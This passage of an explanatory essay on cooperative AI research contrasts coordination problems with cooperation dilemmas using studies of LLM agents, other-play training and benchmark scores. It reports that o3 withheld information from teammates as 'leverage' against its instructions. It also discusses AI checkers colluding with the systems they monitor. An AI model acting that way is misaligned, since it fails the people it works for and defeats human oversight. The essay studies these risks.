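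Small changes in wording can also alter the result. In most of their experiments, Kundu and colleagues told each model what percentage of its decision-making was similar to its partner's. When they gave the percentage that was different instead, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating, and Gemma 4 cooperated only when the difference was zero. Affonso planned tests with different cover stories and goals but did not run them at scale, so some of the differences between companies' models could depend on the prompt.

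Models have probably read about many of these games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models they tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears so often in training data. Neutral names such as F and J hide a game's story, but a model can still recognise its payoffs. A model may also know that people in Schelling's experiment wrote the number 1, so it could answer a focal-point question correctly from memory, without reasoning about its partner.

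Identical copies are a further complication because they can give the same answer without coordinating in any interesting sense. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner, and some had to differ from their partner. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

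| Task | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Different models still matched each other more often than people did, so the models' advantage doesn't come only from playing with copies of themselves. The models also changed their answers when they had to match. Asked for a positive number, they chose 1 in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent when any answer would do.

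Trying to differ from a partner is also a game of pure common interest, since both players win or lose together, but the models did worse at it than people. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its own copy 92 per cent of the time when naming anything, 92 per cent when trying to match and 93 per cent when trying to differ. Its matching score was the highest of all, but the instruction to match apparently did not raise it. Agents also need to differ when they divide up work or avoid choosing the same route, so success at matching is poor evidence of a general ability to coordinate.

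Copies also complicate the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a model's partner makes the same choice as the model with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has one of 1, so cooperating looks better when s is above one half. Many game theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Six of Kundu and colleagues' nine models nevertheless behaved roughly this way. They defected when the prompt put the similarity at zero and were cooperating every time by 60 to 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity.

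A model that reasons like this sacrifices nothing for its partner by cooperating. If its partner is certain to make the same choice, it can't get the 3 for exploiting a cooperator, so it can only choose between 2 for each of them and 1 for each. Two copies that cooperate with each other may therefore still defect against a stranger.

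## Why do AI agents with the same goal still fail each other?

AI agents also fail each other when they all have the same goal and so none could gain by defecting. This is called miscoordination, and it is easier to isolate in machines than in people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that two players on a team may both want to win but still care about who scores, whereas a developer can give two programs exactly the same goal.

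AI agents with the same goal fail each other for two main reasons. They may follow incompatible conventions, or one may have something the other needs and not hand it over.

### Nine good levers and a worse one

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. With nothing to tell the levers apart, they can only pick at random, so they match one time in ten. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. If both pick at random among the nine better levers, they match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points, whereas both pulling the worse lever guarantees them 0.9.

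Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used this game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to show what goes wrong when AI agents learn by self-play, the usual method, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. If the two copies happen to match on lever four, both learn to pull it more often, until they do so every time and score a perfect 1. An agent trained elsewhere settles on a lever in the same way but has no reason to choose lever four, so the separately trained agents will probably have learned different conventions.

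Hu and colleagues used the term "zero-shot coordination" for the problem of doing well with a partner one has never met or trained with. The agents' designers can agree on a general training method, but not on what to do in a particular game. Makers of self-driving cars are in roughly this position, since their cars will meet in traffic situations that nobody has discussed.

### How other-play finds the odd lever

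In other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed, an agent practises with a copy of itself, as in self-play, but the training program first shuffles the labels of anything interchangeable. The nine levers worth 1 are interchangeable, so an agent that always pulls lever four matches its copy only one time in nine, because the copy's "lever four" could be any of them. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent, so its label stays the same, and an agent that always pulls it matches its copy every time.

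If an agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and one of the others the rest of the time, its expected score with a shuffled copy is

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

If each agent picks the 0.9 lever with probability q, their expected payoff is 0.11 when q is 0, 0.9 when q is 1, and never more than 0.9 in between. In the experiment, agents trained by other-play settled on the 0.9 lever and matched partners from separate training runs.

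Other-play resembles Gauthier's advice to the traveller, who redescribed her options as "seek the prominent train" and "pick at random". Here the options become "pull the odd lever" and "pull any of the others". They pay 0.9 and 0.11 if both players choose the same option, and nothing otherwise, which makes the lever game a version of Hi-Lo. Hu and colleagues prove that a designer whose counterpart uses other-play can't do better than to use it too, and that no other equilibrium between training methods pays more. But a designer still needs a reason to expect the counterpart to use it. Hu and colleagues ask what learning rule the designers should agree on, which is a question for the designers as a team.

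They also tried other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give limited hints about colour or number and try to build sequences of cards, for a maximum score of 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so the training program could shuffle them.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
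| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first row shows how badly a nearly perfect team can do with new partners. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play removes such codes because they depend on which colour is which. The agents in the last two rows also practised predicting whether a card was playable, which helped even without other-play.

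Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but it suggests that conventions that still work after shuffling are also easier for people to follow.

### What the designers still have to share

Other-play can leave a tie between strategies. Suppose we add two levers to the game that pay 1.8 each. An agent that picks between them will match a shuffled copy half the time, for an expected 0.9, the same as the odd lever pays. One agent may then learn to pull the odd lever while another learns to pull one of the new levers, and together they will get nothing. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that ties like this keep other-play from being optimal. They added a tie-breaking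 rule that makes it optimal, but they were dissatisfied with it, since zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

The method also requires the game to have interchangeable elements to shuffle, and Hu and colleagues told their program which ones they were. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets agents coordinate on what they are both attending to, a signal that remains useful when a game has no symmetry left. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends the method beyond games of common interest. Each agent maximises its own payoff, while the training program shuffles two possible guesses so that no agent favours one without evidence.

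Two firms that both adopt other-play may not need to write the same code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions that differed in programming details and kept the 11 that learned to play their test game well enough. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and tested them on a single game.

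### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Language models can play a new game from a written description, without training on it. They can also use the meanings of the words, so they might find focal points that other-play ignores. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several small games, including Cat & Dog.

In Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. She can also end the game and take 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and take half a point. If both take "light on" to mean the cat, or both take it to mean the dog, they get 10 every time. If they have never agreed on a code, Alice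 does better to remove the wall, which guarantees them 10 − 5 = 5 points. When Bob is sure to guess, signalling beats that only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that he uses her code.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither code was inherently better, but used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was "dog". Gemini 3 Pro did well with its own copies because it kept to one code, but other models were less consistent. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal.

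Hayler and colleagues also had five models write programs that could play either role. A program averaged 9.75 points when it played both roles, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with a program by a different model. Many programs relied on ordering, but some put "on" before "off" and matched it to the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matches the cat to "off". Alphabetical order wouldn't be reliable across languages either, because the German word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*).

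Still, the meanings of labels sometimes helped. In a similar game with cards numbered 1 and 2, programs by different models averaged 9.5 points out of 10, because nearly all of them used move A to signal card 1 and move C to signal card 2. A method that ignored these labels would have taken a safe 8. But labels and payoffs can favor different choices. When one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow beside it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying one. Like the students in Norwich choosing cities, the models followed different sensible rules.

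As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same short text, telling it to avoid any signal that a different, equally good signal could replace. All 16 pairings of four models then scored 5 in Cat & Dog. But this caution lowers scores when agents have time to develop a code. In a ten-round version of the game, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points without the text and only 50 with it, because they gave up points for the safe option in every round. In another game, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge one at a time, and those with the text sometimes got stuck, each waiting for the other to go first.

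### An ambulance from behind

Agents with the same goal can also fail each other when they follow different conventions, even if each convention works well where everyone shares it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models drove together on a simulated two-lane road as an ambulance approached from behind. They blocked its path in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair of models without this training did so in 2 of 40.

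Each specialised model had learned a rule that works if everyone follows it. Both had the goal of letting the ambulance through, and neither could gain by blocking it. The comparison would have been more informative with two models trained on the same country's rules, since the extra training could have affected their driving in other ways. Hammond and colleagues also note that the simulation was simple, with written descriptions of the road and a few possible moves instead of real sensors and steering.

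The two cars could have avoided the problem by announcing which way they would move, if they'd had time. But communication also relies on conventions. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two agents had to find a route through a maze, each with a map that hid about half the squares. They could say whatever they liked for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. Nearly all 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps.

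One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because the first gave each position as row then column, while the second read it as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same either way, so their first exchange didn't reveal the mistake. OpenAI's o3 did better by first explaining its coordinates in full and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1-mini, which did much worse, explained only what the symbols on the map meant.

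### Help that costs nothing

Agents who understand each other perfectly can still fail if one withholds what the other needs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested for this failure in a setting where helping should have been easy. In each game, ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds in an imaginary company and held 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory listed who held what. Asking for and sending information carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy of anything sent. The prompt told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

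The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. Agents can usually ask in one round and finish in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200 tasks in ten of these two-round cycles. A program that followed this policy completed 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that number, o3-mini 50 per cent and o3 only 17 per cent.

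A low score could mean that agents refused to share or that they were bad at the job. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. An agent that shared freely should have done well when software made all the requests. When software answered the requests instead, an agent should have done well if it knew what to ask for and when to submit its work, even if it was unwilling to share. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the optimum.

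| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared willingly but was bad at asking and submitting. o3 had the opposite problem, since its work was nearly perfect once software did the sharing. The private notes agents wrote before acting support this diagnosis. Of o3's notes, 39 per cent mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Such notes may rationalise a choice instead of explaining it, but here they fit what the agents did.

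Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but this is less convincing, because the model answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained language of this kind. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software took over making the requests, which should have made its work easier. Perhaps it handled so many requests at once poorly.

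A small incentive raised o3's output by 191 per cent, from 34 tasks to 100, though this was still only half the optimum. The sender earned $1,000 for every piece shared, while each task was worth $10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely, gained 1 per cent. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt, with no bonus, raised o3's output by 83 per cent and roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's. Hiding the other agents' earnings raised o3's output by 22 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent, perhaps because Sonnet had been using those figures to follow the group's progress.

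### Whose revenue was the goal?

There is an objection to calling this miscoordination. Sending information did nothing for the sender's own revenue, so whether the agents had the same goal depends on what we count as the goal. Suppose two agents each choose whether to send the other a piece worth 1 to whoever receives it. If each wants only its own revenue, the payoffs are:

| Own revenue | Share | Withhold |
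|---|---|---|
| Share | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Withhold | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent can change its own payoff, so all four outcomes are Nash equilibria. T equals R and P equals S, which means there is no greed and no fear. But the game isn't one of pure common interest, because each agent would rather be the one who receives without sending than the one who sends without receiving. If each wants the group's revenue instead, as the prompt asked, both get the total:

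| Group revenue | Share | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Withhold | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of pure common interest, and sharing is better whatever the other agent does. An agent with this goal therefore faces no coordination problem, and withholding is a mistake. Neither table contains a temptation to defect, so even the agents who shared everything were not cooperating under the narrow definition, though they were cooperating in both games under the broad one.

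A selfish agent has one reason to withhold when the game repeats. Over 20 rounds, it might refuse to send anything until it receives something in return, and refusing doesn't directly lower its own payoff. o3's talk of leverage makes sense as this kind of strategy. But the strategy works badly among ten copies of o3, because they may all wait for someone else to go first.

The large effect of paying the sender a bonus suggests that o3 gave some weight to its own revenue, and the effect of the clearer instructions suggests that it had also misunderstood what the group's goal required. In Davidson and colleagues' maze, where two agents could only succeed or fail together, o3 was quick to exchange information with its copy. The results of the sharing game may reflect how o3 interpreted a prompt with two possible goals more than a general reluctance to help. That ambiguity is still a practical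 problem, because a company that gives its agents a shared instruction may also show each one its own results.

### Will more capable models fix this?

Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but they warn that it could still cause harm in the near term. Davidson and colleagues' results partly support this expectation. Larger models and those that reason before answering tended to do better in the maze, although Grok 3 did worse than the smaller Grok 3 mini. Hayler and colleagues cite a study in which language models from different makers scored higher together at Hanabi as the models got stronger. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with more than 20 for experienced people and more than 24 for the best specially trained agents.

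Results in Cat & Dog are mixed, even among recent models. The table shows how often each model, playing Alice, removed the wall, which is the best choice with an unfamiliar partner.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped all three, especially Claude Opus 5, which improved enormously. But GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than the older GPT-5.2, and the small Qwen3-14B did better than the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking. For GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because it more often led the model to assume that its partner shared its code.

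Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general capability and its output in the sharing game. They tested only eight models, all from 2025, so the result can't rule out a substantial positive or negative relationship. Still, o3 did worse than the less capable o3-mini. The automated versions of the game show that o3 had the skill to complete 95 per cent of the optimum but didn't use it to help.

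However well an agent reasons, it can't work out which code a stranger uses if nothing favours one code over another. Better reasoning can help it recognise that it doesn't know, and then ask or take a safe option. But better reasoning can't repair a faulty communication channel. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a stag hunt that needed three hunters, while software reversed some agents' choices before the others saw them. When the software reversed four of the five agents' choices, the group succeeded only 12 per cent of the time, whereas the original choices would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time.

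Agents may also learn a skill that works only with certain partners. A self-driving car that gives way whenever it is unsure does well among human drivers, who usually go first. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through.

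## What changes if cooperative AI research includes coordination?

The definition of cooperation affects what the people who organise research fund, what they test and how they interpret the results. It does not change the underlying problem, such as two self-driving cars hesitating at a narrow passage.

### Where the boundary runs

Dafoe and colleagues included everything except pure conflict in cooperative AI, so the field covers teams with a single shared goal. They wanted a precise scope because they feared that "cooperative AI" would otherwise blur into AI that is trustworthy or beneficial in general. Alignment research tries to give an AI system the preferences its user intends, and they placed it largely outside the field, which takes agents' preferences as given. A person and a fully aligned AI have pure common interest, which they called an edge case of cooperation. This is a "vertical"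 problem, in which one party, the principal, has priority over the other. They considered "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that all count, central to the field.

Tobias Baumann's thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, limits the field more tightly, to building AI systems that achieve high joint welfare in social dilemmas. Baumann saw games of pure common interest as a step towards cooperative agents, but a particularly easy one because they avoid bargaining, mistrust and deception. His field is still broader than the narrow definition of cooperation, because his social dilemmas include the stag hunt. He also proposed that if a game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, learning agents should end up there and not in a worse equilibrium. Getting to the better of two equilibria is a coordination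 problem, so his field contains plenty of coordination even without games of pure common interest.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Besides miscoordination, they distinguish conflict, in which agents with different goals miss a joint gain, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should compete. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as AI systems become more capable, although miscoordination may become less of a problem. Their labels need some care, because when a couple who prefer different events end up apart, one at the opera and the other at the boxing, that counts as conflict even if each only guessed wrong about the other.

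The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that started with a $15 million commitment, funds research in the field. In its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, the Foundation wrote that the most important failures occur when agents have different objectives, so it was "significantly less likely" to rate work on fully shared goals as high impact. It also gave coordination between self-driving cars as an example of the narrow applications it was less excited about, although Dafoe and colleagues had used self-driving cars as one of their two opening examples.

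In 2026 the Foundation issued a joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British research agency ARIA. The call concerns agents that different people or organisations deploy. Its list of *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work that mainly makes agents more capable, including better at cooperating in general, unless it has a clear safety motive. It also excludes solutions that need one party to control all the agents, and experiments with classic games that offer no credible route to realistic agents. The list doesn't exclude coordination as such. A project to stop rival companies' agents misreading each other in an emergency could qualify, though one to make a single company's agents more generous to each other probably wouldn't.

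None of this is settled. According to *Cooperative AI*, a 2024 post by a Foundation staff member, people in the field had no single definition of it and were still discussing its boundaries. The Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* treats the formal definition of a cooperative agent as an open research question and sets it as an exercise.

### Would companies do the work anyway?

A company loses money when its agents get in each other's way, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. Hammond and colleagues think fully shared goals are most likely to arise where a single principal deploys several agents, and the 2026 call describes most present-day multi-agent systems as teams of this kind. If so, companies will pay for much of the research on pure coordination. The Foundation asks of any project whether someone would do it anyway. Its median grant in early 2025 was close to £150,000,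 which would add little to what a large AI company spends on its own products.

This argument is much weaker when the agents belong to different firms. Suppose two firms' delivery robots use different signals for "I'm about to reverse". A shared signal would be worth 5 to each firm, but switching to the other firm's signal costs 2. If both switch, they swap signals and still don't match.

| Signals | Switch | Keep own |
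|---|---|---|
| Switch | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |
| Keep own | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each firm would rather switch than have no shared signal, but would prefer that the other firm switch. Both may therefore wait while their robots keep colliding. Once one firm has switched, neither gains by changing its signal, so no one has to enforce the standard. The firms need someone to propose a standard, and neither can charge the other for doing so. One criterion in the 2026 call is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem, and this case seems to meet it.

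Timing is another reason not to leave coordination to the market. Dafoe and colleagues argued that research on cooperation is more valuable if it comes early, because cooperation relies on vocabularies, protocols and precedents that are hard to replace later. They worried that society might lock in a bad equilibrium as it deploys more AI systems. More capable agents would not automatically escape such an equilibrium, just as no single driver, however capable, could have switched Sweden's traffic to the right.

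Hammond and colleagues hint at which coordination research will become less useful as AI improves. Agents that share a goal and can talk can coordinate easily, since one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. Research is more likely to stay useful if it studies situations where agents can't do this because they must act in a split second, the problem is too complex to describe, or they must keep information private. The mixed results from games like Cat & Dog are another reason not to assume that general progress in AI will solve every coordination problem.

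The distinction between coordination problems and cooperation dilemmas doesn't separate research with commercial value from research without it. Sellers' agents in an online marketplace face a cooperation dilemma when they are tempted to cheat each other, but the marketplace's owner would profit from stopping them and may well pay for the research. A funder looking for neglected work has to ask who would profit from each project, and the definition of cooperation is little help with that.

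### What does a single score hide?

Suppose a developer tests two agents on equal numbers of coordination problems and cooperation dilemmas. The first succeeds in 95 per cent of the coordination problems and 21 per cent of the dilemmas, while the second succeeds in 58 per cent of each. Both average 58 per cent, though the first is far better at working in a team with one goal and the second is far less likely to exploit a partner. The average also depends on the mix of questions, so a developer could raise an agent's "cooperation score" without changing the agent. With three coordination problems for every dilemma, the first agent would score 76.5 per cent and the second would still score 58.

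This is a good argument against putting coordination into a general measure of cooperation, and real models show the same pattern. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, since superseded, on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each built on one of six games. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from entries in a database of AI risks. The table shows how often some of the models chose what was best for the two sides' total payoff.

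| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Coordination game | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% | 92% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 89% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 92% | 46% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 80% | 61% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tie for the best result in the coordination game, but one made the cooperative choice in three-quarters of the prisoner's dilemmas and the other in fewer than one in ten. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score for different reasons, and they tie only because the benchmark contains 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 180 coordination games. If all six games counted equally, Gemini 3 Flash would lead by 73 to 67. Cobben and colleagues' headline finding, that models fail in 39 per cent of cases, combines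 failure rates of 53 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 20 per cent in the coordination game.

Leaving coordination out would also hide information. Claude Opus 4.5 missed the best joint outcome in 30 per cent of the stag hunts and 32 per cent of the battles of the sexes, but someone who saw only its 98 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma would think it an almost perfect cooperator.

The scores should also be kept apart because a model that defects may be following its instructions, as in CoopEval, whereas no player benefits when a model misses the best outcome in a pure coordination game. In one of GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or to accelerate, while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. GT-HarmBench counts accelerating as a failure, but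 an adviser who recommends it may be serving the minister faithfully.

A good score in a dilemma can also mislead. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a model may cooperate because it isn't strategic enough to pursue its own goal. People who took this as evidence of safe behaviour could be surprised when a more competent successor defects for its own gain.

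### Does alignment become part of the field?

If the field includes pure common interest, then it formally includes a woman and an AI assistant that wants exactly what she wants. They can still fail to coordinate. Suppose an urgent email arrives and she would be happy for either of them to answer it. If each leaves it to the other, nobody answers, and if both reply, the client gets two different dates for the same meeting. This is the friends' problem, except that here the two need to do different things. A sceptic might fear that if the field includes such cases, its researchers will soon be doing ordinary alignment and interface design, and will neglect the bargaining, trust and commitment that Dafoe and colleagues thought alignment researchers were already neglecting.

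Excluding coordination from cooperative AI research would not exclude alignment. If a badly aligned assistant cares about looking helpful, it gains from hiding its mistakes, at the user's expense. The two then have mixed motives, and the assistant is tempted to defect. A field limited to cases where someone is tempted to defect would therefore include the badly aligned assistant and exclude the perfectly aligned one, which can hardly be what supporters of that limit want.

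In practice, people keep alignment out of the field with rules that don't depend on whether coordination is included. The Foundation generally doesn't consider work on aligning one artificial agent with one person, "even if that problem technically does consist of two agents". Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. The worry that including coordination would bring in alignment too is therefore a poor reason to exclude coordination.

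A rule that requires several principals also excludes the most common kind of pure coordination problem, in which one company's agents get in each other's way. Agents that work for different people rarely have exactly the same goals, though some come close. Hammond and colleagues mention two self-driving cars on the same road, for which a collision would do far more harm than either could gain by getting slightly ahead. The rule leaves mostly coordination among agents whose interests nearly coincide or partly conflict, as in stag hunts and disputes over standards. That seems a sensible scope, and it includes more than dilemmas in which agents are tempted to defect.

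Research on both coordination and cooperation is still needed if AI systems are aligned. The 2024 post points out that even two groups that each have their own well-aligned AI can reach an outcome that is bad for both. This could happen to the rival defence ministers with two loyal advisers, or to the owners of two cars that pull opposite ways for an ambulance.

### Would better coordination help agents collude?

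Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense. Suppose two firms each get 3 if both keep their prices high and 1 if both cut them, and price cuts are worth 6 to their customers. If both firms keep their prices high, they gain 4 in total and the customers lose 6. The firms are cooperating by either of the definitions based on payoffs, since those definitions include only the players' payoffs and the customers aren't players.

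Each firm could also undercut the other and take its customers, so a price-fixing deal is a cooperation dilemma. Restricting the field to dilemmas would therefore keep the very research that might help a cartel hold together. As a real example of this concern, Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed.

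Including coordination adds a different worry, which is collusion. Hammond and colleagues also use that term for agents with complementary interests that cooperate in ways their designers don't want. Many proposals for making AI safe rely on systems not cooperating with each other, for example when one AI checks another's work. If the checker and the system being checked wanted the same forbidden outcome, neither would be tempted to betray the other. They would only have to arrive at the same plan, so difficulty in coordinating might be one of the few obstacles. This is the best reason for caution about coordination research, and it is worrying that language models already match each other's answers more often than people do. A reader of the 2024 post raised a similar concern about AI systems colluding to defeat an alignment scheme. The post's author replied that the Foundation's grants already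 prioritized methods for detecting and preventing collusion.

Coordination can also benefit one player more than the other without harming any outsider. The Foundation's course explains this with a battle of the sexes game in which two friends choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. One friend learns by trial and error. The other, who prefers Stravinsky, knows this and always chooses Stravinsky. The learner is never rewarded for choosing Bach and so stops choosing it. From then on, a test that counted only matches would give the friends a perfect score, even though the learner gets 1 each time and the other friend gets 2.

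Dafoe and colleagues answered such worries by hypothesizing that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall. They gave three arguments. By definition, cooperation benefits those who take part, and it harms outsiders only as a side effect. Gains in the ability to threaten and deceive tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both improve. Over the long run, in evolution and in human history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

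The hypothesis is plausible for skills that spread widely, but it is less reassuring when one AI checks another. If the two AIs get better at coordinating with each other, the people who rely on the check are left out, and nothing on their side offsets the AIs' improvement. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when the harm of exclusion outweighs the benefits.

The Foundation tries to support "differential progress", which means advancing abilities that raise welfare in many settings faster than those that are equally useful for deception or manipulation. In coordination research, this would favour developing a published signal that every delivery robot uses before reversing over training agents to find unspoken signals with any stranger. The training could make agents a good deal better at colluding, whereas the published signal adds almost nothing to the robots' ability to collude and anyone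 can inspect it. The 2026 call's exclusion of work on general cooperative capabilities without a safety motive fits this approach, and is a more sensible response to the risk of collusion than a ban on coordination would be.

### Keeping both and reporting them separately

One compromise is to keep coordination and cooperation dilemmas in the same field but never merge their results. Du and colleagues already organise their review of multi-agent learning this way, with a section on each of two main branches: teams with a shared reward and agents with mixed motives. In both branches, every agent has to learn while the others are changing too, and has to cope with partners it has never met. Splitting the field would leave separate groups of researchers working on these same problems. Other difficulties belong to only one branch. When a team gets a single reward, an agent can't easily tell whose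 action earned it. Agents with individual rewards don't have this problem, but they can get stuck in one of many poor equilibria.

Two scores would be better than one but still too few, because the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes combine a need to match with partly conflicting interests. Reporting each game separately, as Cobben and colleagues do in their full results, avoids deciding which score these games belong under. A tester can learn more by changing one payoff at a time. If an agent hunts stag reliably until T, the payoff for deserting a loyal partner, rises above R, its problem is temptation. If it also fails in Hi-Lo, where interests don't conflict, it has trouble coordinating.

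Tilli goes further and proposes testing the separate properties that affect how well agents work together, instead of measuring cooperativeness as one thing. Some properties, such as predicting what another agent will do or having sensible assumptions about strangers, should help in any kind of game. Keeping a promise against one's own interest matters mainly in games where an agent can gain by breaking it. Testing these properties separately could explain why agents fail to cooperate, while a single score only records that they failed. But Tilli acknowledges that leaving out or misdefining an important property might make earlier results obsolete.

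Reporting results separately for each game still wouldn't reveal collusion, because an agent can get the same score for cooperating with a cartel partner as for cooperating with a disarmament partner. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues that evaluators should also ask who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it. He suggests publishing a "mechanism card" for each arrangement that supports cooperation, such as contracts or reputation systems. The card would list the arrangement's requirements, its theoretical guarantees, how well it worked in tests and any safety failures observed.

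One practical weakness of the compromise is that people like a single number. Cobben and colleagues report results for every game, but the figure in their abstract is the combined 39 per cent. It can also be hard to tell which of the separate results applies. When GPT-5.1 sorted the 1,612 risks in the database, it classified 604 as involving several parties acting strategically, and matched each of these to about three of the six games on average. The ambiguity mostly disappeared once a scenario had definite stakes, since two people who read 30 of the finished scenarios agreed on the game in 26. But a developer worried about a real risk doesn't start with a finished scenario, so she has to work out whether anyone will be tempted to defect before she knows which score to look at.
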